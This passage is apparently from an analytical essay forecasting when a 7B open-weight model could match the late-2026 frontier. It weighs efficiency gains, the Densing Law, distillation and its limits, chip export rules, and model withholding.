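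Suppose one developer spends $1 million on training and another spends $1 billion. If efficiency improves tenfold, the first can build what used to cost $10 million, and the second can build what would have cost $10 billion. The first has moved closer to the old frontier, but the leader still has a thousand times as much to spend. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the smaller developer would need almost four years to reach the leader's starting level. At a 16-fold yearly gain it would need two and a half years, and at 60-fold less than two.

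The same reasoning applies to parameters, because most methods that improve a 7B model can also improve a much larger one. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the frontier would gain 29 points over the 25 months in the fast calculation. Leaders also tend to raise their budgets faster than others and keep some methods secret, which Pilz and colleagues expect to widen the gap.

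Small developers can catch up fully when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can barely improve them. Many ordinary uses of language models may have a similar ceiling. For example, someone who wants a correct summary of a letter won't notice a difference between a model that can already write one and a more capable model.

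Open weights also give people access to a model without paying for its training. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and nobody can recall it. Pilz and colleagues therefore consider the time between leading developers discovering an ability and others gaining wide access to it especially important for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws, because defenders have only that long to prepare.

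### Whether the pace can last

Small models gained much of their reasoning ability by training on the written reasoning of larger ones, a form of distillation, but the supply of such text may shrink. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and that closed developers now obscure their models' reasoning. A small model trained only on final answers gets far less help with the intermediate steps. The Information reported that DeepSeek was already facing this problem. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

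Access to chips is another constraint. The US government has tightened its rules on renting computing capacity in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and the developer of the GLM models has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware gives a projection that the lag of Chinese models could grow from between three and six months to as much as nine.

These limits would probably affect 7B models late and indirectly. A developer of small models doesn't need a closed teacher if a large open one is good enough, and open models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their reasoning in full. Nobody can withdraw the weights already released. But if large open models fall further behind the frontier, the small models trained on their outputs will eventually fall behind too.

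The Densing Law may depend less on distillation than the recent gains in reasoning do, since it covers only base models. Xiao and colleagues found that pruned or distilled models were usually less dense than the larger models they came from. Gemma 2 9B was the only exception among those they compared. They suspect developers had not trained the compressed models for long enough.

A closed developer can also withhold its best model or offer it only to selected customers. Outsiders then can't train on its answers, and the published lag leaves out the time before release. If a company keeps a model private for six months and open developers match it eight months after its release, the measured lag is eight months, although the ability took 14 months to spread. More withholding could therefore slow diffusion while the measured lag stayed the same or even shrank.

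Some of the past gains will also be hard to repeat. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training data. Increasing the amount of data again by the same factor as from LLaMA to Llama 3 would require about 160 trillion tokens, and the supply of public data can barely keep up with demand, according to Tsinghua University. Developers can generate synthetic data with other models, but then they again depend on good teacher models.

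### The case for an early date and the case for a late one

People who expect fast diffusion can point out that the pace has held through several changes of method. Developers first trained small models for longer on cleaner data, then distilled reasoning into them, and neither method required making the models larger. On one broad index, a small model overtook a much larger one faster than the Densing Law predicts, and on another, a small model came close to doing so. Open models have also become useful for paid work. Cloutier and colleagues argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. The reasoning of these newer models is visible, so developers of small models have better teachers than before. Xiao and colleagues add that investment drives the trend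 and that AI systems may eventually speed it up by doing research themselves. On this view, a 7B model could match the late-2026 frontier in mathematics, science questions and short programs by the start of 2029 or earlier.

The opposing case is that these trends may not apply to today's frontier. The Densing Law relies on five tests that frontier developers have since outgrown, and its data end in April 2025. Cloutier and colleagues warn that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a small model may match the old frontier on the old tests just as people start to care about something else. The best models of 2026 stand out mostly on long tasks with many steps, and no one has measured a halving time for those. Nor has anyone shown that better training can make up for a 7B model's missing factual knowledge without a search tool.

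The case for an early date is stronger for tasks whose answers a program can check, because developers can produce training data for them without a closed teacher model. For long agent tasks, the choice between 25 and 86 months is still largely a guess. Osman's forecast will provide some evidence in late 2027 if somebody tests the best model that runs on a gaming card against GLM-5.2 on unpublished long agent tasks.
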